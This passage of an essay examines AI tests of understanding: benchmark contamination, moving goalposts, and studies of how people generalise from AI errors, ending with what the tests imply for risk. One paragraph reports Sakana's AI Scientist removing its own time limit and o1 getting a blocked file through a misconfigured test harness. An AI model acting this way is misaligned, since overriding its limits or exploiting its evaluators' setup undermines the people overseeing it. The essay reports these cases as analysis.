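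Other informal tests never spread. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes "vibe-testing", in which people try models on tasks like those in their own work and judge the answers by their own criteria. When the researchers rewrote benchmark questions to suit particular users, several comparisons between models gave the opposite result. Rewriting the questions without the personal element mostly left the results unchanged. A private test like this is little use for judging understanding in general, but it can help its writer choose a model, and it doesn't wear out as a famous question does.

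### How a famous question loses its value

In the earlier example, a system with the ability passed 90 percent of the time and one without it 10 percent, so a pass had a diagnostic value of 9. Suppose the question becomes famous and the answer is all over the web. A system without the ability may then pass 90 percent of the time by repeating what it has read. A system with the ability improves only a little, say to 95 percent, because it was nearly always right already. The value of a pass falls to 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06. After seeing a pass, someone who began at even odds would be only 51 percent confident that the system has the ability, instead of 90 percent.

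Failing a worn-out test is still some evidence about a model, while passing it is almost none. Before the answer was public, a failure multiplied the odds by 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and lowered the same person's estimate from 50 percent to 10. Afterwards, it multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.1, or 0.5, and lowers the estimate from 50 percent to 33.

Replacing the question at this point is reasonable, just as it is fair for a teacher to write a new exam on the same subject after finding that the old one has leaked.

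To find out whether a company has trained a model on a famous question, people can try similar questions that aren't famous. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle, and readers often ask how he knows that companies aren't training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), he replied that if a model ever drew an excellent one, he would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse drawings would reveal that the company had trained for the pelican.

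Castillo made this comparison in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026), using eight animals and six vehicles. According to Willison (2026), seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, and two other models helped rate the results. Pelicans came sixth among the animals, and bicycles came fifth among the vehicles. This is some evidence against special training, which should have put both near the top. It is not proof because, as Castillo points out, a pelican may simply be harder to draw than a cat, so a company could have trained on pelicans and still had them rank below the easier animals.

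### The AI effect

People also drop tests that haven't leaked. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Prospect magazine quotes a related remark by Rodney Brooks, an AI researcher at MIT: "every time we figure out a piece ..." Prospect gives the example of handwriting recognition. Once it became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI.

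Brooks's remark suggests that the critics had been impressed by an ability partly because they couldn't imagine how a machine would do it, and changed their minds once it was explained. Having an explanation is a poor reason to deny that the machine is intelligent, because a full explanation of how a brain plays checkers might seem no more magical.

Krašovec offers a different explanation. People experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they assume that the two go together. When a capable machine obviously isn't self-aware, they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent. On this account, the ELIZA effect was common when programs were weak because users could treat a program as a person without seriously believing it was one, as they do with a puppet. Krašovec thinks it has since become rare, but that is doubtful now that some people fall in love with chatbots.

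Critics objected to both Turing's test and the pronoun puzzles years before machines passed them, which doesn't quite fit Krašovec's further claim that the denial always comes after a machine has succeeded. But wide agreement with the critics often does come afterwards.

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford tested for the AI effect in an experiment (Simmons 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). They listed ten traits that people share with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor and holding beliefs. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits higher. Santoro and Monin had also expected this group to rate the shared traits lower, but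 it didn't.

This is a milder effect than the one McCorduck described. The readers gave more weight to what machines seemed to lack, but machines' skill at logic didn't lead them to decide that logic was unimportant. However, they were rating what makes someone human, and a person could think logic essential to being human and still deny that a machine using it is thinking.

### Alexander's three explanations and a reply

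Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, from September 2024, goes through a series of tests that machines had met without convincing anyone, including chess, pronoun puzzles, poetry and new mathematical proofs. Alexander considers three explanations:

- Imitating intelligence without having it is easier than people expected. ELIZA is the clearest example.
- People's egos are so fragile that they will never accept a machine as intelligent.
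- "Intelligence" is a meaningless concept. Whenever people learn how something intelligent works, they find only search, statistics or pattern matching, and the kinds of intelligence that still impress them are the ones they don't yet understand.

He accepts all three explanations to some extent. Any single advance tends to look to him like a mere trick, but when he considers many together, the critics seem to be changing their criteria after machines meet them. On balance, he leans toward the third explanation.

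Rad Geek People's Daily's *What I'm Reading*, a short reply on another blog, agrees that moving goalposts are a big problem and that people who propose tests should think about it more. But it rejects the idea that intelligence is meaningless. The writer calls intelligence a family-resemblance concept, meaning that its cases share overlapping similarities but no single common feature. "Game" is the usual example. The reply also says, correctly, that the parts of something intelligent don't have to be intelligent themselves. A single molecule of water isn't wet, but wetness is still a meaningful concept.

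If intelligence is a concept of this kind, people can drop a test without being vain or dishonest. The test picked out one feature that had always come together with others in humans. When a machine had that feature alone, people noticed for the first time that they had been relying on the others. The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example about friendship. A student who had made friends online, entirely through text, realized after thinking about AI companions that these friendships included an unstated assumption that the friends would meet if one traveled near the other.

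Disagreements of this kind can persist even when people largely agree on the evidence. In 2023 a research team said that an early version of a leading model showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do the full range of mental tasks that people can do. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), critics largely agreed with the team about what the model had done, but not about whether it counted as general intelligence.

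Alexander's essay then finds the same pattern in signs of danger. In 2010, he writes, it was easy to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users, do things its creators didn't want, edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI had done all of these things in some form, and each time the details made it seem boring. The AI Scientist, a program from the Japanese company Sakana, removed a time limit on its own work because its coding tool had received "out of time" as an error message and fixed the error. Testers asked OpenAI's o1, code-named Strawberry, to hack into a protected file, but they had made the file inaccessible by mistake. The model got the file through a badly configured part of their own system.

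Alexander concludes that perhaps "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it", which would make it hard to agree on a warning sign in advance. But the parallel with intelligence is imperfect. We may have reason to think a chess program less intelligent once we learn that it only searches through moves. Explaining why a program removed its time limit may help engineers prevent a repeat, but the program still removed it. A test for danger should therefore depend mainly on what a system did and could do next, and less on how impressive the explanation is.

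### Did the skeptics move the goalposts?

Marcus told Alexander in 2022 that the "overall goalposts have remained the same" since before he had heard of GPT-2. He said that he and Davis had always demanded reliable reasoning about physical objects, living things, other people and practical problems. Their questions were only examples, so a model might answer them and still fail new ones of the same kind. He also suspected that companies might have added the published questions to their training data.

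Marcus has kept one of his challenges unchanged since 2014. Hoffmann's *‘Not on the Best Path’* reports Marcus's proposal that an AI should watch a new film and answer questions about it, such as why the characters acted as they did or why a line was funny. He thought the models available at the time of the interview would be right only some of the time, and much less reliably than an average person.

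In 2026 Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made the opposite accusation in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable ability across many situations, including new ones. In their view, people who say it has arrived have weakened the definition to high benchmark scores or the ability to do economically useful work.

The choice of definition can have commercial consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025 so that an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. To do so, the panel would first need to decide what AGI means.

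The skeptics are right that the demand for general reliability is old, but they seldom say how much reliability would be enough. In 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, though he added that it might take three paragraphs to break the model instead of one. He accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, yet saw "zero qualitative change". Without a stated threshold, a model could make a hundredth as many mistakes and still fail, and so could a person. Alexander made a similar point in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* by putting Marcus's questions to a five-year-old.

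This vagueness frustrates his critics. A reader commenting on *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 online post, parodied him as complaining that AI has solved all but one of a set of famous mathematical problems and needs a new approach for the last. The 2026 article has a milder version of the same fault. It dismisses AI's solutions to some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as rapid recombination of known techniques, but doesn't say what mathematics would count as impressive. AI systems have since solved much more famous problems.

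Some critics doubt machine understanding for a reason that doesn't depend on any test. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* starts from Ada Lovelace's remark in the 1840s that a computer can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and concludes that each new feat shows progress by the programmers, not thinking by the machine. This position is consistent because it treats every feat the same way, but that also means no test result could ever count against it. It fits older programs better than language models, because engineers train a neural network largely because they don't know how to write down the rules for the task.

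### Fair revision and evasion

*Summits and Goalposts* borrows the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating revisions to a theory. A progressive revision predicts something new. When astronomers found that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted, they proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. A degenerating revision accounts for past observations without predicting anything new, as when followers of Ptolemy kept adding circles to their model of the planets' orbits.

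The essay applies this to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. Leading models scored about 5 percent on the first version at the time and about 80 percent in late 2024. A second version followed in 2025. The third, released in March 2026, requires the system to explore and set its own goals. The essay treats these changes as fair because each version comes with an account of what is still missing and a score that would show a system has it.

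Together with the objections to Marcus, this suggests four conditions for a fair revision:

- The critic explains how a system could have passed the old test without the ability, preferably with evidence that one did.
- The critic says in advance what result would count as passing the new test.
- People pass the new test under the same conditions.
- The critic gives some credit for passing the old one.

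The revision of the Winograd challenge easily meets the first condition, because Elazar and colleagues had found hidden clues in the sentences. WinoGrande, the harder test, also had a clear scoring rule and a human baseline. But when the designers declared their own challenge defeated in 2022, they didn't say what result on another test would convince them that a machine had common sense. The revision was fair on the whole, but the designers gave very little credit for the pass and should have conceded more.

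Replacing "strawberry" with "blueberry" or an invented word hardly revises the letter-counting test. It tests the same skill with an answer that is less likely to be in the training data, people can do it, and nobody disputes the marking. But some people had taken the failure to show that models lack the concept of a letter. By the same reasoning, correct counts in unfamiliar words are evidence that a model has the concept. It would be evasive for those people to dismiss the results as mere counting and bring up the car wash question instead.

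### Proposals for better tests

One proposal is to stop relying on single tasks. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop at Stanford where researchers discussed borrowing methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures traits nobody can observe directly. Psychologists give people many tests and look at which results correlate. If people who do well on one kind of reasoning problem also tend to do well on others, that is evidence of an underlying ability.

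A model's abilities may not correlate in the way a person's do, so researchers would first have to find out which tasks correlate for AI. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the organizers, thinks models probably have a very different set of underlying traits from people.

The participants also discussed the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, as when people take a model's "reasoning" to be what they mean by reasoning in a person. The jangle fallacy is to treat related things as unrelated because they have different names. In one exercise, participants stood in different parts of the room to show how far they agreed with deliberately controversial statements about AI. They showed almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI or whether it is a basic property of these systems. Until researchers agree more on such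 questions, better statistics will only partly help, because people will still disagree about what a high score measures.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, has proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, which is much closer to a traditional informal test (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915.

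Other reports give an earlier date and a different theory. In 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese article, the system's knowledge stops in 1901 and it has to come up with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, dates that version to February 2026 and adds Einstein's other major results of 1905, such as his explanation of the photoelectric effect. Unlike a system with knowledge up to 1901, one with knowledge up to 1911 would already have special relativity and Einstein's first ideas about gravity.

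The proposal's great advantage is that the training data can't contain the answer, provided researchers keep out all later material, including modern introductions to old books. They would also have to avoid giving the system hints, since they already know the theory it has to find. With those precautions, a pass would be very strong evidence of scientific creativity, because a system would be extremely unlikely to arrive at the right equations by luck.

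A failure would show almost nothing about a system's ability, because nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too. Suppose that a system as good as an excellent physicist of that time had a 1 percent chance of finding general relativity, and a system without that ability had practically none. A failure would then lower the odds that the system had the ability by only about 1 percent. There is also far less text from before 1911 than companies use to train modern models, so a system might fail because it had learned too little physics or too little language.

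The article on 虎嗅网 predicts that current AI would fail the 1901 version. It argues that special relativity required giving up the assumption of absolute time, and that a language model judges what is reasonable by the texts it learned from, all of which took that assumption for granted. The model might notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light, and even list many possible solutions, but it wouldn't know which one was worth pursuing. The prediction may be right, but the argument can't replace running the test, which would show whether a system can reject an assumption that all its sources share.

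## What people infer from a single success or failure

People who see a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" often conclude that they can't trust it with harder work either. That would be a reasonable conclusion about a person, but an AI's abilities can be much more uneven.

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI. They worked out what someone who assumes this should believe after seeing one right or wrong answer from an AI, then tested whether people do believe it.

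### The ability model

The ability model is a simple account of how people judge one another. In it, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and that failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Designers of school tests use similar models to estimate students' ability from their answers.

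Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees the student answer one question. The table shows what the teacher should believe afterwards, given invented failure rates.

| Question | Able students fail | Weak students fail | Chance the student is able, after a failure | Chance the student is able, after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 20% | 9% | 55% |
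| Hard | 50% | 80% | 38% | 71% |

Failing the easy question has a diagnostic value of 0.02 / 0.20, or 0.1, so even odds that the student is able become 1 to 10. Failing the hard question has a value of 0.50 / 0.80, or about 0.63, which changes the odds much less because able students often fail it too. Getting the hard question right is more informative than getting the easy one right, since most weak students also answer the easy one correctly.

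The same reasoning goes wrong for an AI whose mistakes don't depend on how hard people find the questions. Suppose a good AI system fails 15 percent of questions, easy or hard, and a poor one fails 40 percent. Any failure then has a diagnostic value of 0.375 and lowers the chance that the system is good from 50 percent to 27. Someone who applied the figures for students would lower it to 9 percent after a failure on an easy question, which is much too pessimistic, and only to 38 percent after a failure on a hard one, which is too optimistic. After a success on a hard question, they would put the chance at 71 percent when it should be 59.

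People may project only partly. Dreyfuss and Raux represent the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for an AI as a weighted average:

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. They expect it to be high when someone knows little about which tasks are hard for the AI, because human performance is then the best guide available.

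### Predicting ChatGPT's math answers

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks on which an AI's success was unrelated to how hard people found them. They collected 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international test for students from fourth grade to high school. An average of about 42 adults tried each problem, and the share who got it wrong was the measure of its difficulty. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 percent of the problems right, compared with 67 percent for people. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly all the adults solved.

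Other participants then earned small bonuses for accurate predictions. One group of 911 predicted ChatGPT's answers, and another group of 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group expected ChatGPT to get 80 percent of the problems right, which was close to its actual success rate. But they expected it to get about 90 percent of the easiest problems right and only 65 percent of the hardest, when its actual success rate hardly varied with difficulty.

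As problems got harder, their expectations for ChatGPT fell about half as fast as the other group's expectations for a person. Perhaps people only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or perhaps they think computers are generally better at math and so less likely to struggle. The second explanation seems to account for some of the difference, because among participants most optimistic about other people's math, expectations for a person fell at nearly the same rate as expectations for ChatGPT.

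In the next part of the experiment, each participant made a prediction about one hard problem, learned how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and made the prediction again. As the ability model implies, a success raised expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. For ChatGPT, the problem's difficulty had considerably less effect after a failure. Seeing it succeed on a hard problem instead of an easy one raised the prediction by an estimated 13 or so percentage points, while seeing it fail an easy problem instead of a hard one lowered the prediction by only about 5.

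People did project in the case most like a viral mistake, but the effect was modest. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also reason directly from one problem to similar ones. People always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant, even if it was a worse sign of ability.

### Giving the AI all the work or none

Someone who projects fully should end up giving an AI all the work or none of it. For example, a manager might use an AI only for hard tasks and see that it does better than people. A manager who assumes there is just one scale of ability will conclude that the AI must also beat people at easy tasks, and will hand those over too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, under full projection, using the AI for only one kind of task is never a stable choice, even when it would be the best one.

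In their experiment, participants gave each of 60 math problems to either a person or an AI and learned whether the answer was right. People succeeded 78 percent of the time on the 30 grade-school problems and 23 percent of the time on the 30 high-school problems. The AI succeeded 66 percent of the time on both. Participants then chose who would do a final ten problems of each kind. Giving the AI only the high-school problems would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving it everything and 10.1 for giving it nothing.

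For one group, the AI was called Morgan, had a humanlike logo and produced its sample answers as if someone were typing. The other group knew it only as a "black box". At the end, 34 percent of the first group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15 percent of the second. The first group was also less likely to make the best choice (55 percent compared with 73 percent). A humanlike presentation apparently makes people more likely to assume that the AI has humanlike strengths and weaknesses.

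These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier sample of 309, people also fully adopted the black box less often, but they did not make the best choice more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers told the second sample which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level. Calling the AI a black box also lowered people's general expectations of it, which would reduce full adoption even if nobody projected. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for initial expectations, but a presentation that changed only projection would be more convincing. Since more than half of the Morgan group made the best choice, 60 rounds of feedback were apparently enough for many people to notice that the AI's pattern differed from a person's.

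### Odd answers to parents' questions

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a real chatbot on ParentData, a website about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey matches a user's question to the closest one on a stored list and displays the answer to that question, which people have already checked. When Dewey makes a mistake, it therefore usually gives a good answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

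Some of these mistakes are stranger than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misunderstood the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger. The researchers found five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, users had asked the same question in different words, and parents had rated the two answers equally useless but considered one a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

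They then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for 451 of them and odd mistakes for the other 454. Expectations of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80 percent more in the group that saw odd mistakes, and trust fell 75 percent more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles, 39 percent of the group that saw odd mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the group that saw reasonable ones.

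Within three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second had used the chatbot. That is only about 6 people compared with 15, so it is weak evidence about lasting behavior. The evidence on what people believed and chose at the time is much stronger. Both groups judged the same chatbot, with the same overall accuracy, so its quality can't explain why their expectations differed.

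Odd mistakes may be less harmful to users than plausible ones. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once, but can miss a more plausible misunderstanding.

Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, because a typical user knows very little about how an AI works and it may be sensible to start from how well a person would do. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each task separately would eventually make fewer systematic mistakes, but would need many more examples. This is a fair defense of projection as a first guess, but not of keeping that guess despite evidence against it or being very confident in it after one screenshot.

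Experience with AI may not be enough to correct such guesses. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make choices about things like risky bets and sharing money, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals' predictions also leaned toward their own choices. Participants with more experience of AI did this about as much as the others, and their predictions were no more accurate. The experiment tested preferences, which often have no right answer, so it shows only a related kind of projection.

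### From one question to another

Ability in school math can plausibly be treated as a single level. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examined how far people generalize across subjects, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks in areas such as law, chemistry and logic. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

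For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate at all, which suggests that they don't judge the whole system by every answer. To find the pairs for which they did revise it, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to predict when people would change their minds. The predicted chance of a change averaged 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

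People's judgments also fit the ability model in some cases. They were unlikely to revise their expectations for a difficult chemistry question after a model correctly answered a basic question about color, but more likely to do so after it got the color question wrong. One survey participant explained a judgment by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

Successes misled people too. For example, Llama 2 correctly worked out what share of extra income people would spend. This made participants more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic problem wrong. It also kept track of the players on a soccer team as they swapped positions, but failed on an almost identical question.

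Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, larger models can do more harm by making people overconfident. They scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally, but lowest when a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392 and the expectations came from BERT's simulation of people. With that weighting, the score is also almost entirely an average over the questions a model got wrong, so getting fewer wrong barely raised GPT-4's score.

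A smaller experiment in the same study is better evidence that people's usual way of generalizing works better for other people than for AI. Participants saw an answer to a chemistry or logic question and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. They didn't know whether the source was a person or a language model, so they had to reason the same way about both. When the source was a person, their predictions were more accurate and their confidence was more clearly related to how often the source was right.

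People expect AI to be less varied than a person in one respect. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people take 16 short trivia quizzes on art history, video games, cities and math. After each quiz, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate as the people in each subject.

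Participants who never saw the real scores expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. Participants who saw the scores after every quiz still expected an AI's results to correlate much more strongly across subjects than a person's, although the real correlations were about the same. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias.

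This finding complicates the idea of human projection. People seem to assume that an AI finds the same tasks hard as they do, but not that it has specialties as they do. Someone who does badly on a geography quiz may still know a lot about video games, and people seem slower to allow for that in an AI. The finding need not conflict with Vafa and colleagues' result that most answers didn't change people's beliefs about other questions. A score on a 12-question quiz is much more evidence than a single answer, so it could reasonably affect expectations more widely.

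A failure can also affect people's opinion of other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on government uses of AI, such as allocating benefits. Participants generalized an AI's failures more broadly than a human official's. One explanation is that people see AI systems as more alike than humans are. The same habit would lead someone to blame GPT-6 for a spelling mistake by the older model behind ChatGPT's voice mode.

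### Trust after errors

Mistakes on easy tasks may lower people's estimates of a program's accuracy more than other mistakes do. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants judged a program that sorted sentences into categories and was right 73 percent of the time. On average, they thought it was right 66 percent of the time when its mistakes were on sentences that people find easy to sort, and 78 percent when they were on sentences that are impossible to sort. The researchers suggest that people estimate how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily.

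This is a different problem from projection. Someone who projects may know exactly how many mistakes an AI made and still draw too strong a conclusion from the easy ones. The participants who remembered obvious mistakes better got the number itself wrong.

People also compare an AI with themselves. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants tried to recognize images, first alone and then with a recommendation from an automated aid, and rated their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. A success raised trust more if the participant had got the answer wrong, and a failure lowered trust somewhat more if the participant had got it right, though the evidence for this second effect was marginal.

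An apparent loss of trust after an AI makes a mistake can have another cause. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI gave advice that contradicted something they were nearly certain of. On the next task, they changed their estimate in response to the AI's advice 10.7 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent in other cases. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point and was no longer statistically significant. Much of the original gap probably came from people who seldom followed the AI's advice anyway. People still moved very slightly less toward the advice.

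With ordinary feedback, people may even react too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 participants saw an AI's answers to questions about grammar, travel and pictures. They saw ten answers of each kind and estimated after each one how likely the AI was to be right in future, according to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data. Their estimates changed less than the rules of probability would require. They also carried their opinion of the AI from one kind of task to the next, although the tasks were unrelated.

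### When easy errors made little difference

The main evidence against a strong effect of errors on easy tasks comes from a preregistered experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They expected errors on easy tasks to put people off an AI more than errors on hard ones. They recruited 577 American adults, who first watched an AI tool make ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

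Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, and those who used it earned 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth, so a person who thought it had a 50 percent chance of success should bid 25 cents.

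More errors lowered the bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

The experiment did not confirm the prediction, but it could have missed a small effect. Anthis and colleagues had designed it to detect a difference of about 5 cents, and the true difference could plausibly be zero or as much as 3 cents, which is how much two additional errors lowered the bids. The bids also weren't very sensitive to the tool's performance, falling only 6 cents between one error and five. If people had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, they should have bid about 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a drop of 20 cents.

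Before and after the task, participants in the same experiment also rated how useful they expected AI to be to them, and these ratings did fall more after easy errors than after hard ones. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People who followed AI news more closely didn't, perhaps because they already expected AI to fail at some easy things.

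The way people saw the errors may explain more of the disagreement with Dreyfuss and Raux. In the math experiment, participants learned about one answer and had to guess the rest, so they had little to rely on except how a person would do. The diagram tool made ten attempts in order of difficulty, and participants then saw a summary that included its error rate. They could see, without assuming anything about human ability, that it failed on simple diagrams and managed complex ones. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may accept an AI with unusual strengths and weaknesses as long as the pattern is clear, as they do with a calculator, which is excellent at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

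The average bid could also have hidden what people learned. Participants bid on both simple and complex diagrams. Someone who had seen the tool fail on the simple ones might sensibly have bid less for those and more for the complex ones, leaving the average about the same.

The two experiments also differed in how hard their hardest tasks were. The most complex diagram that participants watched the tool attempt had only seven boxes and one fork, and most adults could draw it. In the math experiment, nearly nine in ten people failed the hardest problems. If participants thought any competent tool should manage all of the diagrams, they would have seen every error as a failure on a fairly easy task, and the ability model would predict little difference between those errors.

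On this reading, projection should be strongest when someone sees only a single surprising answer, which is how most people come across the strawberry and car wash questions. Nobody has tested this directly by showing some people an odd mistake on its own and others the same mistake as part of a longer record.

These experiments measured trust, bids, use and predictions of accuracy, but not views about risk. A lower opinion of an AI's accuracy could make people more or less afraid of it. Someone who has just seen a chatbot fail at spelling might think it too incompetent to be dangerous, or might worry more because its mistakes are hard to predict.

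## What the tests do to judgments of AI risk

People who share screenshots of AI's silly mistakes often conclude that AI won't take over the world soon. Others may see a machine explain a joke and start to worry that AI will. Both groups are using a test of understanding to judge danger, which requires many assumptions that the test can't establish.

The reassuring argument needs four premises:

- The system got an easy question wrong.
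- A system that gets such an easy question wrong doesn't understand.
- A system that doesn't understand can't do serious harm.
- Its successors won't be able to for a long time either.

The mistake is usually real, although people sometimes blame the wrong model for it. But "understand" is ambiguous. If it means having the abilities that go with understanding in people, a system without them might well be harmless, but one mistake can't show that they are missing. To think it can is to project human patterns onto the system. If it means conscious comprehension, perhaps no AI system has any, but a system can do harm without it, just as a program can break into a computer without knowing what it is doing.

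The premise about successors has often been wrong too. Within months of the question becoming famous, a reasoning model could correctly count the r's in "strawberry".

A model's failure on an easy question should give little reassurance about its risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack, and then sees it miscount the letters in a word. If models capable of such an attack miscount 15 percent of the time and other models 20 percent, the mistake has a diagnostic value of 0.75 and lowers the estimate to about 8 percent. If the model instead fails a realistic hacking exercise, which capable models fail 10 percent of the time and others 90 percent, the estimate falls to about 1 percent.

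### Abilities that bear on harm

Breaking encryption is one ability that does bear on harm. In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key and read the messages. RSA is safe only because nobody knows a fast way to find the primes on an ordinary computer when they are large enough.

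On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number set as a public challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes, each 135 digits long, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs, the chips that companies also use to train AI. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running throughout.

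This was a feat of software engineering rather than a new way of factoring, and a person was directing it. It doesn't threaten the 2048-bit keys in common use, which Ivezic says are still out of reach for ordinary computers. But the ability to adapt difficult software to run fast on a thousand chips is useful to attackers as well as researchers. Asking Claude whether to walk or drive to the car wash would have been little help in predicting that ability.

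A single model can combine such skill with surprising mistakes. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success.

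METR did draw a reassuring conclusion from its tests, which was that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. Such a project depends on reading instructions correctly and pursuing the right goal, but not on spelling, so misreading instructions and pursuing the wrong goal are good reasons to doubt that a system could run one alone.

### When the mistakes are the danger

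Skeptics about machine understanding answer the reassuring argument differently, by arguing that unreliable systems are a risk of their own. Once people give a system real work and permissions, its mistakes have consequences, and odd mistakes are hard to prepare for. Marcus, for example, is a skeptic who shares Hinton's worry about where AI is heading.

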